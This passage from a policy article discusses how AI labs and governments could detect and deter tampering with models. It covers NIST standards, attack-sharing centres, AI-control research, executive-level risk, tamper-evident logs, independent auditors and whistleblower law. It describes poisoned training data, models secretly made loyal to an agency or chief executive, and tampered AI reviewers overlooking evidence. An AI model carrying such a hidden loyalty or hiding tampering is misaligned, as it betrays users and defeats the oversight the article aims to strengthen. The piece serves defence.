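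The second recommendation is a set of voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government body. The standards would cover both theft and tampering, with three levels matching SL3 to SL5. They would include ways to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using, and which specification the lab used in training. Government agencies could use the standards when deciding whose models to buy.

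Third, the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where labs, data-centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks. A lab that found a poisoned dataset from a supplier could warn the others before they trained on it. Banerjee and Aarne want these exchanges explicitly protected from antitrust law, because competitors may otherwise fear that sharing details of an attack is illegal.

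Meserole agrees that companies need clearer antitrust guidance but would rather strengthen existing channels than build new ones. His organisation already runs an information-sharing agreement among its members, and he argues that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that industry schemes lack government participation. The two approaches could be combined if agencies joined an existing channel and companies had legal protection for what they disclose.

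Cooperation on software flaws already works somewhat like this. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026) describes how OpenAI and its partners brought in the White House's Super Intelligence Force and other agencies while responding to flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Sharing a warning about tampering at a lab is harder than sharing one about a flaw in public software, though, because it may reveal how the lab trains its models.

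The fourth recommendation is to hire three programme managers at government research agencies. One would fund ways to detect subverted models, another would work on securing the infrastructure, and the third would work on AI control, or limiting the damage a possibly compromised model can do in use. This would address problems that no security rule can solve yet, such as finding subtly poisoned data among trillions of tokens.

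Giving governments a large role also has risks. An agency with deep access to a lab could misuse that access, or ask the lab to make a model loyal to the agency. Red teams don't need permanent access or the ability to change a production model, so a lab could give them temporary accounts on copied systems and record everything they do. That would keep much of the benefit of government involvement with less risk.

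### When the threat comes from the top

Most of these proposals assume that a lab's leaders want to prevent tampering, but Forethought considers those leaders the greatest risk for secret loyalties. A chief executive may be able to approve an exception to a security rule or replace anyone who objects.

Current governance leaves many decisions with executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group advises on safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the scaling policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create. An executive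 who wanted to hide a change to a model would therefore have influence over the process meant to find it.

Secrecy can make this worse. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees, while other staff would see versions with minimal redactions. The company said some information was too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. The change may well reduce leaks, but it also means fewer people can compare the full reports with what they see at work.

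Letting more people read a lab's training records makes it more likely that someone will report a hidden change, but also more likely that an intruder will take over a reader's account. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a particular change, and an intruder has a 0.1% chance per year of taking over each reader's account. With n independent readers, the chance that somebody reports the change is 1 − 0.99^n, and the chance that the intruder gets at least one account within a year is 1 − 0.999^n.

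| People who can read the records | Chance that someone reports the change | Yearly chance that an intruder gains a reader's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

Cutting the number of readers from 200 to 20 would make an intrusion about nine times less likely, but it would probably also mean that nobody reports the change. These estimates use invented inputs and assume that readers are independent of one another, which real readers are not. An executive who chose the 20 might pick loyal colleagues, which would further lower the chance of a report.

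The last column measures the risk of exposure rather than tampering, because these accounts can read the records but not change the model. A lab can therefore give very few people write access while letting many more see who changed what. The shared record could list the file, the time, the author, the approvers and a hash, without revealing the valuable technique in the file. If an entry looked odd, a smaller group with permission to open the file could investigate.

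#### Logs and auditors beyond an executive's control

A chief executive may be able to order the lab's administrators to alter a log or stop recording. To guard against this, the lab could regularly send the latest hash of the log to an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor should know how often to expect a new hash, so that it can ask the lab to explain any gaps.

Anthropic plans to use AI to search its central records, but a tampered model might overlook evidence of tampering, as a tampered AI code reviewer might. An outside auditor could search the same records with another developer's model and have people judge any differences between the results.

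OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and METR could provide part of this independence. ITPro reports that Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Either assessment might find a loyalty planted in a model. But a model that secretly serves the developer's chief executive might be following the developer's intentions as the executive understands them, so auditors would need to compare its behaviour with the approved specification.

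Investigators need access as much as expertise. In a letter to OpenAI, the congressman Greg Casar criticised the company's use of "hand-picked investigators" after the Hugging Face attack. According to Casar (2026), the investigators had six days of supervised access, could not see all the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary in May. If an investigation of tampering had similar limits, an executive could hide a change to a model by choosing which weeks the investigators examined.

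An auditor should therefore be able to choose the records it inspects, return without much notice and report serious findings to someone other than the chief executive. Anthropic's policy meets some of these conditions. When Anthropic uses external reviewers for a Risk Report, they must not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve their selection. They may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The company planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' access, funding and independence.

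#### Employees who report a change

An employee may see an improper order as it is given, whereas auditors only visit a lab or sample its records. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. It offers more than one recipient for reports, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who might be the person secretly ordering a change to a model.

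SB 53 gives staff some protection that a lab cannot withdraw. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reporting certain dangers and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. However, the law's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed an unexplained change to a grader might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and the engineer might not know whether the change broke any law.
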